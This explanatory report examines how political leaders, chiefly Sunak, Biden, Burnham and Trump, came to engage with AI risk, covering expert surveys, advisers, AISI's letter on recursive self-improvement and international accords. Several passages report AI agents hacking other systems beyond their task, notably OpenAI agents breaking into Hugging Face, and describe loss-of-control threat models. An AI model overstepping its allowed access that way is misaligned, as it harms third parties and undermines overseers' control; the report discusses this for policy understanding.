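# Political leaders' engagement with AI risk and the role of AI advisers in government

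## What does it mean for a head of government to engage with AI risk?

A head of government leads a country's executive, as the prime minister does in Britain and the president does in the United States. Engagement means what that leader personally does about a subject, from asking for a briefing to backing a law. Since 2023, presidents and prime ministers have given speeches about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hosted summits on it, signed orders and set up offices, and several have appointed personal AI advisers. They were responding to warnings from researchers and, unusually, from the companies that build the technology.

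### What the warnings are about

Most of the warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, an introduction to these models that the UK government wrote before the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, noted that they could already do many kinds of tasks, that developers were adding tools to extend them, and that they might be more capable than officials had been able to assess.

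AI risk, in this debate, means large-scale harm from advanced AI. Its two main forms are catastrophic misuse, where people use a model to develop a weapon or attack a country's infrastructure, for example, and loss of control, where people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, if a system pursues the goal it was given by a route nobody intended. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a small example from that summer, when a swarm of 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI hacked into a rival company to solve a problem. The fear is that a far more capable system could behave similarly while running something important. Researchers at the House of Lords Library give weapons and financial systems as examples, and add that the likelihood,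 nature and timing of such an event are all highly uncertain. Job losses and biased decisions are separate harms, and a leader may care a great deal about those and hardly at all about AI risk.

Many of those who worry about AI risk feel urgency because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each improved system does the next round of building, so progress could speed up while people have less time to check the results. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes the process as already emerging in frontier companies, where AI systems automate parts of their own development. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models, wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's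 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, AISI's staff thought recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, and knew of no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. They also told Burnham that they "remain highly uncertain".

### How likely is catastrophe?

Experts disagree so widely about the risk from AI that a leader can find an estimate of almost any size. AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The researchers who answered in December 2024 gave a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results,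 which AI Impacts published in September 2026. About half (51%) gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in an earlier round ranged from 0% to 100%. Only one in ten of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and the organisers think the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies.

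Much of the spread in risk estimates comes from what people count as a catastrophe. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the panel put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more, assuming that governments and companies took no extra precautions. But "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much lower threshold, and its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.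 A bad enough cyberattack could meet that threshold without killing anyone.

Estimates of AI risk also depend on who is asked. The 59 respondents to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, all attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers between 5% and 95%. The organisers say that people in such a group have probably already concluded that the danger deserves dedicated work.

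O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking for probabilities because they think a single figure hides how uncertain researchers are and how much their views vary. In mid-2024 they asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and job losses were each named more often, and 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. These results are a useful corrective to the headlines, but they don't show how likely researchers think extinction is. A researcher can put extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud. The 3% also leaves out some people who fear loss of control, because the team counted worries about "alignment and control", 4% of the answers, separately.

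The figures reflect a disagreement about what AI is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 experts and found two clusters. Experts in one see AI as a controllable tool, without goals of its own, that we can always turn off, while those in the other expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried experts also tended to know the least about safety research. Nearly two thirds of the sample either had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the idea that advanced systems will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. Field treats this as a gap in knowledge that better communication could close. The causation could also run the other way, since people who find a danger far-fetched seldom read about it. Still, 77% of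 the sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many who doubt the worst predictions want someone to work on the problem.

### A ladder of engagement

A leader who hears all this can respond with anything from a phone call to an Act of Parliament. These responses can be sorted into five levels: attention, a stated position, government machinery, commitments and binding rules. Each level generally requires more of a leader than the last.

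Attention means time spent on briefings, meetings and calls. Shortly before Andy Burnham took office in July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham's AI Question* that AI was not a priority for him. But on the last weekend of November, Burnham spoke by phone with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the official account of his evidence to a parliamentary committee two days later, records that he pressed both on what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do.

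A stated position is a view that others can hold the leader to. Two leaders gave theirs within hours of each other at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). President Donald Trump again called AI concerns a "hoax" and said he would resist attempts to rein in the technology. Burnham said that governments must heed industry insiders' warnings of an existential risk. Both are positions on AI risk, so a leader's rung shows how far their engagement has gone but not its direction.

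Machinery consists of the people, offices and budgets that keep working when the leader's attention is elsewhere. Burnham moved AISI into the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, and in November he announced a Cabinet committee on AI with himself as chair. His government's Budget added £500 million for several purposes, including testing frontier AI. AISI's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

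Commitments are promises between governments, or from companies to governments, that no court enforces. In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman in Downing Street, and the three agreed to give British government experts early access to their newest models for safety testing. ПульсХаб's Russian-language article *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025) gives this account and adds that the testers rarely published their results or made clear whether the companies had acted on them. In 2026, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether it was considering legal requirements.

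Binding rules are laws that companies must obey whether or not they agree. Britain still has none for frontier AI. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than a year after the election the government had still not put a bill before Parliament, as a Labour contributor complained in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). In its account of the November hearing, Burnham's office promised to pass a cyber security bill. The bill would toughen the rules for essential services such as energy and water, bring data centres into scope and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These binding rules would bear on AI-assisted attacks, but they would not govern how a company trains or tests a frontier model.

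A leader can engage a great deal with AI in one way and very little in another. Keir Starmer won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised a law on frontier AI companies. Within days he commissioned Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to write a national plan for AI, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, and he later endorsed it in a foreword. In *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan*, Starmer (2025) opened with a stroke patient whose blood clot doctors had found with the help of AI, and called the technology "the defining opportunity of our generation". Few prime ministers have given AI more of their time so early in office, but nearly all of that effort went into AI as a source of growth and better services, and the promised law did not appear. Calling for binding rules is a more ambitious form of engagement, though still far short of enacting them. Before the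 2026 General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, urged binding safety measures for advanced AI.

### What only the leader can do

The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned gave the main responsibility for dealing with AI risks to the developers of general-purpose models and to the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. They judged the public to be among the most exposed to these risks and the least able to do anything about them. Many people in a government can act on that responsibility, but a few powers belong to the head of government.

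A head of government controls the agenda. Burnham has committed to putting AI at the top of the G20's agenda when Britain leads the group of large economies in 2027, aiming for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. A technology minister could only suggest this. Leaders also settle disputes between departments. Officials who want AI investment will sometimes disagree with officials who worry about security, and someone senior to both has to decide. This is a practical reason for a prime minister to chair the Cabinet committee in person.

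Leaders can move money and staff at short notice. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions in November 2026, which Burnham said AI tools had enabled, he ordered an urgent investigation and asked his most senior official, the Cabinet Secretary, for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences. Leaders also appoint people and decide who attends meetings. They can deal directly with other leaders and company heads, who will generally take a prime minister's call.

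These powers have limits. According to Downing Street, Burnham "asked" the AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing. He could not order Anthropic or OpenAI, which are American companies, to be transparent or undergo testing. A prime minister needs Parliament to change the law, and a president needs Congress.

### Who informs the leader

No head of government has time to read the research on AI, so much depends on who briefs them on it. An AI adviser is someone a head of government appoints to advise them directly on AI, without running a department. Clifford has held that role in Britain. Such an adviser has access to the leader but usually has little budget and no authority over officials. An AI czar, as the American press uses the term, is a White House official who coordinates AI policy across agencies, and so has to get other departments to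 act as well as advise the president. A minister holds public office, makes decisions and answers for them in parliament. In July 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gained the right to attend Cabinet, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

A special envoy represents the leader on one subject, mostly abroad, and reports back on what other governments think. An advisory council is a group of outsiders, often academics and executives, who keep their own jobs and meet occasionally to give collective advice. A chief scientific adviser advises on all of science, including during emergencies such as pandemics and floods, and leaders value the post for its independence.

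The staff of a testing institute supply measurements. When AISI published its first public report on trends in frontier AI in December 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* stated that the report was not meant to recommend policy. One finding was that the time AISI's testers needed to discover a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations. The letter to Burnham eleven months later went well beyond measurement, giving a judgement about where the whole field was heading.

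The same person can move between advisory and ministerial roles. Patrick Vallance was the British government's chief scientific adviser from 2018 to 2023 and then became science minister. In July 2026 Burnham made him chair of a new AI taskforce, reporting directly to the prime minister. The taskforce's remit is growth and public services, so even a leader's closest source of advice on AI may have little to do with AI risk.

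This leaves three questions. Why do leaders take up AI risk when they do, and why do their responses differ so much? What do their advisers do, and whose interests do they bring with them? Does any of this improve policy, in the sense that a government acts on good evidence, in time, and with lasting results?

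## What brings a head of government to take AI risk seriously?

Three heads of government have taken up AI risk and left a record detailed enough to follow almost week by week: Rishi Sunak in the spring of 2023, Joe Biden over the course of that year, and Andy Burnham between July and December 2026. The leaders, their aides and their visitors have all offered explanations for this interest. Dates help to check these explanations, since a letter can't have prompted a phone call made the day before it arrived.

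### Sunak, spring 2023

Sunak started acting on AI before he met the people who build it. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, his government set up a £100 million taskforce on the new models, based on Britain's Covid vaccine unit. In May he discussed AI with the other G7 leaders at their summit in Hiroshima. On 24 May he met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei at Downing Street, where they agreed to give British officials early access to their models.

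According to two people cited in TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak's meeting with leading AI CEOs began politely with what AI could do for the British economy. Sunak then surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. The joint statement that followed, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), records that they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak himself recalls the executives playing a larger part. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled being told that AI was improving ever faster and would affect the state, the labour market and the country's security. He said the speed had surprised even the executives. Both accounts could be right, since he may have raised the subject and then found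 the answers more worrying than he expected.

TIME's sources said Sunak asked the three men why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That sounds like the one-sentence extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The UK Government's press release of 7 June, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, also dates the experts' warning to "last week". Sunak may have heard about the statement early, because the organisers had to collect signatures before they published it. Or TIME's sources, looking back after more than a year, may have confused two events.

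The timing matters for working out why Sunak decided to host a summit. TIME's sources say he invited the executives to it on 24 May. If they are right, he had decided on a summit before the extinction statement came out, and the statement gave him a public justification for it. If they have merged two events here too, the statement could have prompted his decision.

Sunak's government was talking about AI in much darker terms by early June. Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on the taskforce, told TalkTV that within about two years AI could help create cyber and biological weapons that "could kill many humans". Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, Clifford said, "I think it is not zero." The Independent's *AI could ‘kill many humans’ within two years, says Sunak adviser* reported the interview as Sunak set off for Washington, where he hoped to persuade Biden that Britain should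 be at the centre of international AI regulation.

Sunak wanted to strengthen Britain's position in AI as well as make the technology safer. He wanted Britain to host a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency and, as ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) reported, a research centre modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Ada Derana's *UK to host world’s first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) set the announcement against his "often uphill battle to show the UK's post-Brexit relevance". The press release partly promotes Britain to investors. It mentions OpenAI's and Anthropic's new London offices and Palantir's choice of Britain as its European base for AI development, and it credits Brexit with letting the country act faster. On 12 June, Sunak linked the two aims, telling a London technology conference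 that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". Hosting was still a risky way to win prestige because, as the Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* points out, nobody could guarantee concrete announcements beforehand.

### Biden, 2023

Biden began to engage with AI risk in the same spring. At a meeting with his science advisers on 4 April 2023, he said that AI could be dangerous but that it remained to be seen whether it was. On 4 May he dropped in on a White House meeting between Vice President Kamala Harris and the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and told them that their work had enormous potential and enormous danger. In June he met researchers and campaigners in San Francisco, several of them critics of the industry.

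The best-known account of what moved President Joe Biden to take AI risk seriously comes from Bruce Reed, then his deputy chief of staff, who ran much of the White House's work on AI. In an Associated Press article published on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his executive order on AI, Reed said that Biden had been as impressed and alarmed as anyone. Biden had seen fake AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can turn a few seconds of someone's speech into an invented conversation. His science council had devoted two meetings to AI. At Camp David he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine. Reed, who watched it with him, said that if Biden had not been worried before the film, it gave him plenty more to worry about.

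The film is a weak explanation for Biden's concern about AI. It opened in July 2023, months after he had called AI potentially dangerous in front of his advisers and then the companies, and even Reed described it as adding to an existing worry. Reed was also speaking on the day the White House presented the order to the public, when an aide has good reason to portray the president as curious and engaged.

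The demonstrations Biden saw are a more plausible cause. Listeners have to imagine the future systems that scientists describe, but a president can hear a cloned voice for himself and readily see what someone could do with a fake recording of him. However, the demonstrations showed impersonation and fraud, which are different harms from loss of control.

### Burnham, July to November 2026

Burnham took office on 20 July 2026 promising "the biggest changes in the last forty years", by which he meant public services, the cost of living and moving power out of London. His team had thought about AI mainly as a tool for that programme. Manthorpe, who spoke to people around him before he took office, found that they hoped to use AI to reinvent public services and to spread its economic benefits to other regions, and asked whether it could stay a low priority after "an AI shock". Three days into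 the new government, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, warned that his domestic agenda had to leave room for geopolitics, because a few American and Chinese companies control the most advanced models and might not share them on good terms. The Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, later wrote that AI had been "largely peripheral" for Burnham that July.

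Burnham decided early on to give his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, the right to attend Cabinet. In November he told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" and "wasn't necessarily convinced of the need for that", but was now "extremely relieved" that he had agreed. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he credited Narayan with raising everyone's understanding of AI far above its level a few months earlier.

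AI came up at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. One Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned, warning that the race to build self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives", and another, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safe. Later that month, he took up the insiders' warnings in his United Nations speech. His position had already shifted considerably by the end of September, two months before the event usually credited with the change.

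That event was the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which began on the evening of Thursday 26 November. The department took its online pension and benefit services down as a precaution, and some stayed down for more than 48 hours. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* reported that the department drafted in 600 extra staff to answer phones. Regular payments continued, and the government found no evidence that the attackers had taken personal data. Burnham said the "speed and nature of the activity" indicated AI tools. Investigators had not yet worked out who was responsible.

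The attack came amid other failures. Vanguard's *World at AI 'tipping point', UK PM warns* (2026) reports that systems at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration had gone down in recent weeks, and that hackers had accessed data held by the retailers Next and Asos. A hack of supermarket software had caused meat suppliers' fridges to warm up. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

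He telephoned Amodei and Hassabis on Saturday 28 November. AISI's letter is dated the following day. On Monday he read parts of it aloud to the Liaison Committee, a panel of parliamentary committee chairs.

### AISI's letter of 29 November

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that the trend is accelerating. They drew on three years of AISI's own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to a summary of the figures by the Russian business publication Inc. Russia, Anthropic's model Claude did most of the work in fewer than 1% of the company's research tasks in February 2026. By August it did so in 26%, under human supervision. Also according to Inc. Russia, the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents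 that did about half a working day's work each day at the start of the year, and that has since risen to nearly six working days' work.

None of these companies has yet fully automated AI development, and Anthropic has not recorded a fully autonomous process for developing a new model. But the directors argued that partial automation is dangerous too. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. Mistakes those systems miss can then affect the next generation of models, which will do more of the building and checking. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, so a government may find out about this late.

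The directors' central judgement, which they marked as highly uncertain, was that AI's capabilities could, if nothing changes, outpace people's "ability to oversee and control them". They were equally unsure whether AI could build more capable AI without human involvement. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence consists of the companies' own estimates.

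That last caveat matters most. AISI can measure some things itself. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of hacking task AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. AISI can't measure research inside Anthropic in the same way. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has come closer because Anthropic gave it internal data and documents. In a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, said METR had found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of 2024 and most of 2025. The letter added that METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration but was far from sure of that. White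 refused to give MPs the unredacted report and accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

### The four guardrails and the Manchester Compact

Burnham's proposals to MPs were mostly about control. He called for an urgent international agreement on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
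- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept away from bad actors.

Burnham wants G20 members to sign the Manchester Compact on this basis at the leaders' summit in November 2027. The Straits Times reported that he accepted the world couldn't wait that long to act. AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and 10 Downing Street says Burnham is opening AISI's expertise to other countries.

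The guardrails are still principles. The second and third could become specific duties to report and to admit inspectors, while the fourth is closer to a hope. AISI's planned standards are voluntary, and Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, told ITPro that this is too weak. He thinks Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, since the companies are unlikely to disclose information voluntarily. Amodei endorsed Burnham's call the same day, saying that the principle of human control "needs real mechanisms behind it", and announced that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV.

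### Candidate mechanisms

The simplest explanation is that someone the leader trusts keeps raising the subject. If so, the leader's engagement should deepen when that person gains access, and the leader's views should come to resemble theirs. Narayan's case fits this well. He entered Cabinet in July, and Burnham credits him for what followed. Clifford's warnings in June 2023 match Sunak's language that month, though it is hard to tell who influenced whom.

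Keir Starmer was advised by Clifford and later by Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer. Few leaders have had an adviser so close to the evidence about dangerous capabilities, yet the law on frontier AI companies that Starmer had promised never appeared. A good adviser seems to help when a leader has room for the subject among their priorities. In *Rishi Sunak On AI* (Elliott, 2026), Sunak similarly argues that a prime minister can drive only a handful of personal priorities through the system. He thinks AI should be one of three, and he wishes he had done more about it himself.

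Company leaders are another possible influence. If they do the persuading, a head of government should change position after meeting them and prefer measures they can accept. Sunak fits both, since he came away with an agreement on voluntary access. But Burnham had already warned of existential risk at the UN and was already dealing with an attack when he rang Amodei and Hassabis, and his office says he was questioning them. Biden had also voiced his worry a month before he met the executives. Company leaders may have more influence through public statements than private meetings, because a warning from people with a commercial interest in the technology is surprising enough to get a politician's attention. Sceptics reply that talk of enormous power can also be good advertising. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, noted in September that some people were dismissing the warnings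 as "marketing hype" before the companies' stock market flotations, though he wanted a treaty whether or not they were right.

If shocks make leaders take AI risk seriously, a sudden turn should follow soon after visible harm. November 2026 looks like that, as Burnham announced a new Cabinet committee and an international campaign within four days of the attack. In 2023 there was no comparable harm, only the surprise of ChatGPT, so a shock of that kind can't be necessary. The response in 2026 also doesn't match the attack. Criminals or a hostile state using AI to break into a benefits system is misuse, and the obvious answer is better cyber defences. Guardrails on human control address a different worry, the one in AISI's letter. The attack probably made Burnham and his audience ready to listen, and much of what he said then came from the letter.

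The influence of public opinion is harder to judge. Concern about AI rose in 2023, as leaders were starting to engage with its risks. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. But leaders do not seem to simply follow opinion, since American policy changed after Trump, who dismisses such worries, replaced Biden, even though Pew's figure was still 50% in June 2025.

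Public concern also differs from salience, since people can dislike a technology for years without it affecting how they vote. Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI's salience had grown since July, which suggests that politicians respond more to sudden attention than to steady unease. Even then, they may try to calm people rather than regulate. Sunak said in 2026 that the West has a "trust deficit" on AI, and he worries that it will lead governments to over-regulate or ban the technology, or people not to use it.

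If leaders take up AI risk to gain international standing, they should be expected to do so when they have an international platform, and to favour summits and agreements over domestic law. Both British episodes fit, since Sunak wanted a post-Brexit role for Britain and Burnham is about to lead the G20. Robert Booth of The Guardian, also quoted in The Week, expects Burnham to try to make Britain a go-between, as Harold Macmillan was for Kennedy and Khrushchev. AISI is part of the appeal. Cavanaugh and Singer note that it was the only non-American body with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, and they see such strengths as leverage. The wish for standing explains how leaders respond to AI risk better than why they worry about it, since prime ministers can seek prestige through many subjects and Burnham's first choice was not AI.

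Evidence from the government's own testers could not have prompted Sunak's engagement in 2023, because the testing body was created as a result of it. Three years later, its officials, who had no product to sell, gave Burnham a judgement he could read out to MPs with its uncertainty intact. His is therefore the strongest case of such evidence leading a head of government to take AI risk seriously. It is not entirely separate from the influence of company leaders, however, since much of the letter's evidence on recursive self-improvement came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

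### How far to trust these accounts

The evidence for all of this is thin, because leaders and aides explain themselves afterwards and have reasons to tell the story in a certain way. Burnham has an interest in showing that he listens and learns. Sunak has recalled what Amodei told him in 2023, and he now has advisory jobs at Microsoft and at Amodei's company, Anthropic.

The causes also came close together. Between 24 May and 7 June 2023, Sunak met the executives, read or heard about the extinction statement and prepared for a visit to Washington. For Burnham, an attack, two phone calls and a letter came within four days, and he had also been talking to AISI. No one can say what he would have done after only one of them. This section covers all three leaders because they acted. A fair test would also include leaders who had the same briefings and did nothing, but those leaders rarely give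 interviews about it.

Critics of Burnham say he is an anxious prime minister reacting to headlines. Andrew McDonald of Politico wrote that Downing Street feels it needs to "show that it has a grip on the issue" as "scary AI stories" multiply. Burnham's own language gives this criticism some support, since he told MPs the world was at a "tipping point", a firmer phrase than anything in the passages he read from AISI's letter. Tom Ough of UnHerd makes nearly the opposite complaint, that it "reflects poorly on him that it has taken this long".

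Part of the reply to the first charge is that Narayan's seat in Cabinet and the UN speech both came before the attack. Trends in hacking ability and automated research also do not depend on one week of bad news. Burnham read out AISI's doubts along with its warning, and said that he did not want to be alarmist and that it was not "all doom". Headlines probably did determine when he made AI a personal priority, but most subjects reach a prime minister that way, and the timing is weak evidence about whether the worry is justified.

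It does make the priority fragile. Sunak told Elliott that a government in political trouble stops governing and concentrates on survival, and the G20 leaders do not meet in Manchester until November 2027.

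## Why do leaders who hear the same warnings choose different policies?

By September 2026, Donald Trump and Andy Burnham had heard much the same warnings about AI. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk had supported him. Both leaders could call any of these men, and both had a government institute that tested frontier models. Yet at the United Nations that month, Burnham took up the warnings and Trump dismissed them.

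### Trump's case against new rules

Trump's main argument is about China. On 14 September he wrote on social media that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres and that only China was happy about it. He added that people were worrying about AI only because the United States was so far ahead, and that they should not "kill the Golden Goose". Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) notes that building AI infrastructure has supplied a large share of American growth in his second term. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom Trump made his AI czar that autumn, made the argument more calmly. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* quotes him as saying, "The risk of not being first is high."

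Trump also thinks the government already has the powers it needs. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reported that he claimed "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over technology companies and said at the UN that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. As an example, he said his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. The Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic's models a security risk, and one of the company's more advanced models had been temporarily banned.

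Trump objects to AI rules that Congress or other countries write in advance, but not to government power over AI companies. He would rather decide case by case, which helps explain his remark that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

Trump doubts the warnings. At the UN he said that the people who had predicted global warming would kill everyone in 12 years were now predicting that AI would kill us all, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called some of the existential warnings exaggerated and thinks companies should bear the main responsibility for safety. Vice President JD Vance is suspicious of the companies' motives. He said that so many frontier companies "begging the government to regulate them" feels like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Yeni Şafak's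 *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*. But he also said the administration wanted to "regulate smartly" and be thoughtful about the risk.

The official documents are less dismissive than the posts. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office, and in December 2025 he signed another to protect AI companies from differing state laws. But in his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), he acknowledged that advanced AI brings new national security considerations, while refusing to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive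 order after postponement last month* (2026).

### From "no brakes" to "joint guardrails"

Between September and November 2026, Trump's words about working with China changed far more than his government's actions did. On 24 September, before receiving Xi Jinping at the White House, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, adding, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" During the visit, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to ensure that AI's development was "always under human control". The Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) also reports that Bessent had met his Chinese counterpart in New York that week. They had agreed to start an AI dialogue, and Bessent had proposed that each country notify the other of incidents.

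By 26 September the American and Chinese governments had announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. Trump told reporters the same day that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he was still asking, "Why would I want to do anything?" According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he didn't want to open up American technology to China because he estimated that America led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half".

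He asked that on 29 September, the day he and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI. The executives were Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia. They agreed that companies with frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment (whether they do what people intend) during training and deployment. An internal team and then an outside auditor should check that this monitoring works, and an independent board committee should oversee everything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents of roughly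 that kind.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no penalties, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that nobody has settled who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Several executives who attended the White House meeting, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called Trump unserious about the risks. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the four measures into law, which is more than Trump had conceded two weeks earlier.

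Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported Bessent as saying they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. That day, Trump was still warning that regulation could hamper innovation. The next day he told reporters in Washington that Xi liked the term "super intelligence" too. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said, so the two were going to do "some joint guardrails".

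Nobody has said what these guardrails will be or when the two governments will negotiate them. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes as background that a run of technology outages at home had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and that voters of both parties had opposed unrestricted building of data centres in the midterm elections. His administration had also tightened curbs on China's access to chips days before the summit. Trump had called the warnings a hoax in September, so the remark is a real change of language, but as policy it so far adds little to the dialogue that Bessent had arranged.

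### Paris, Delhi and Beijing

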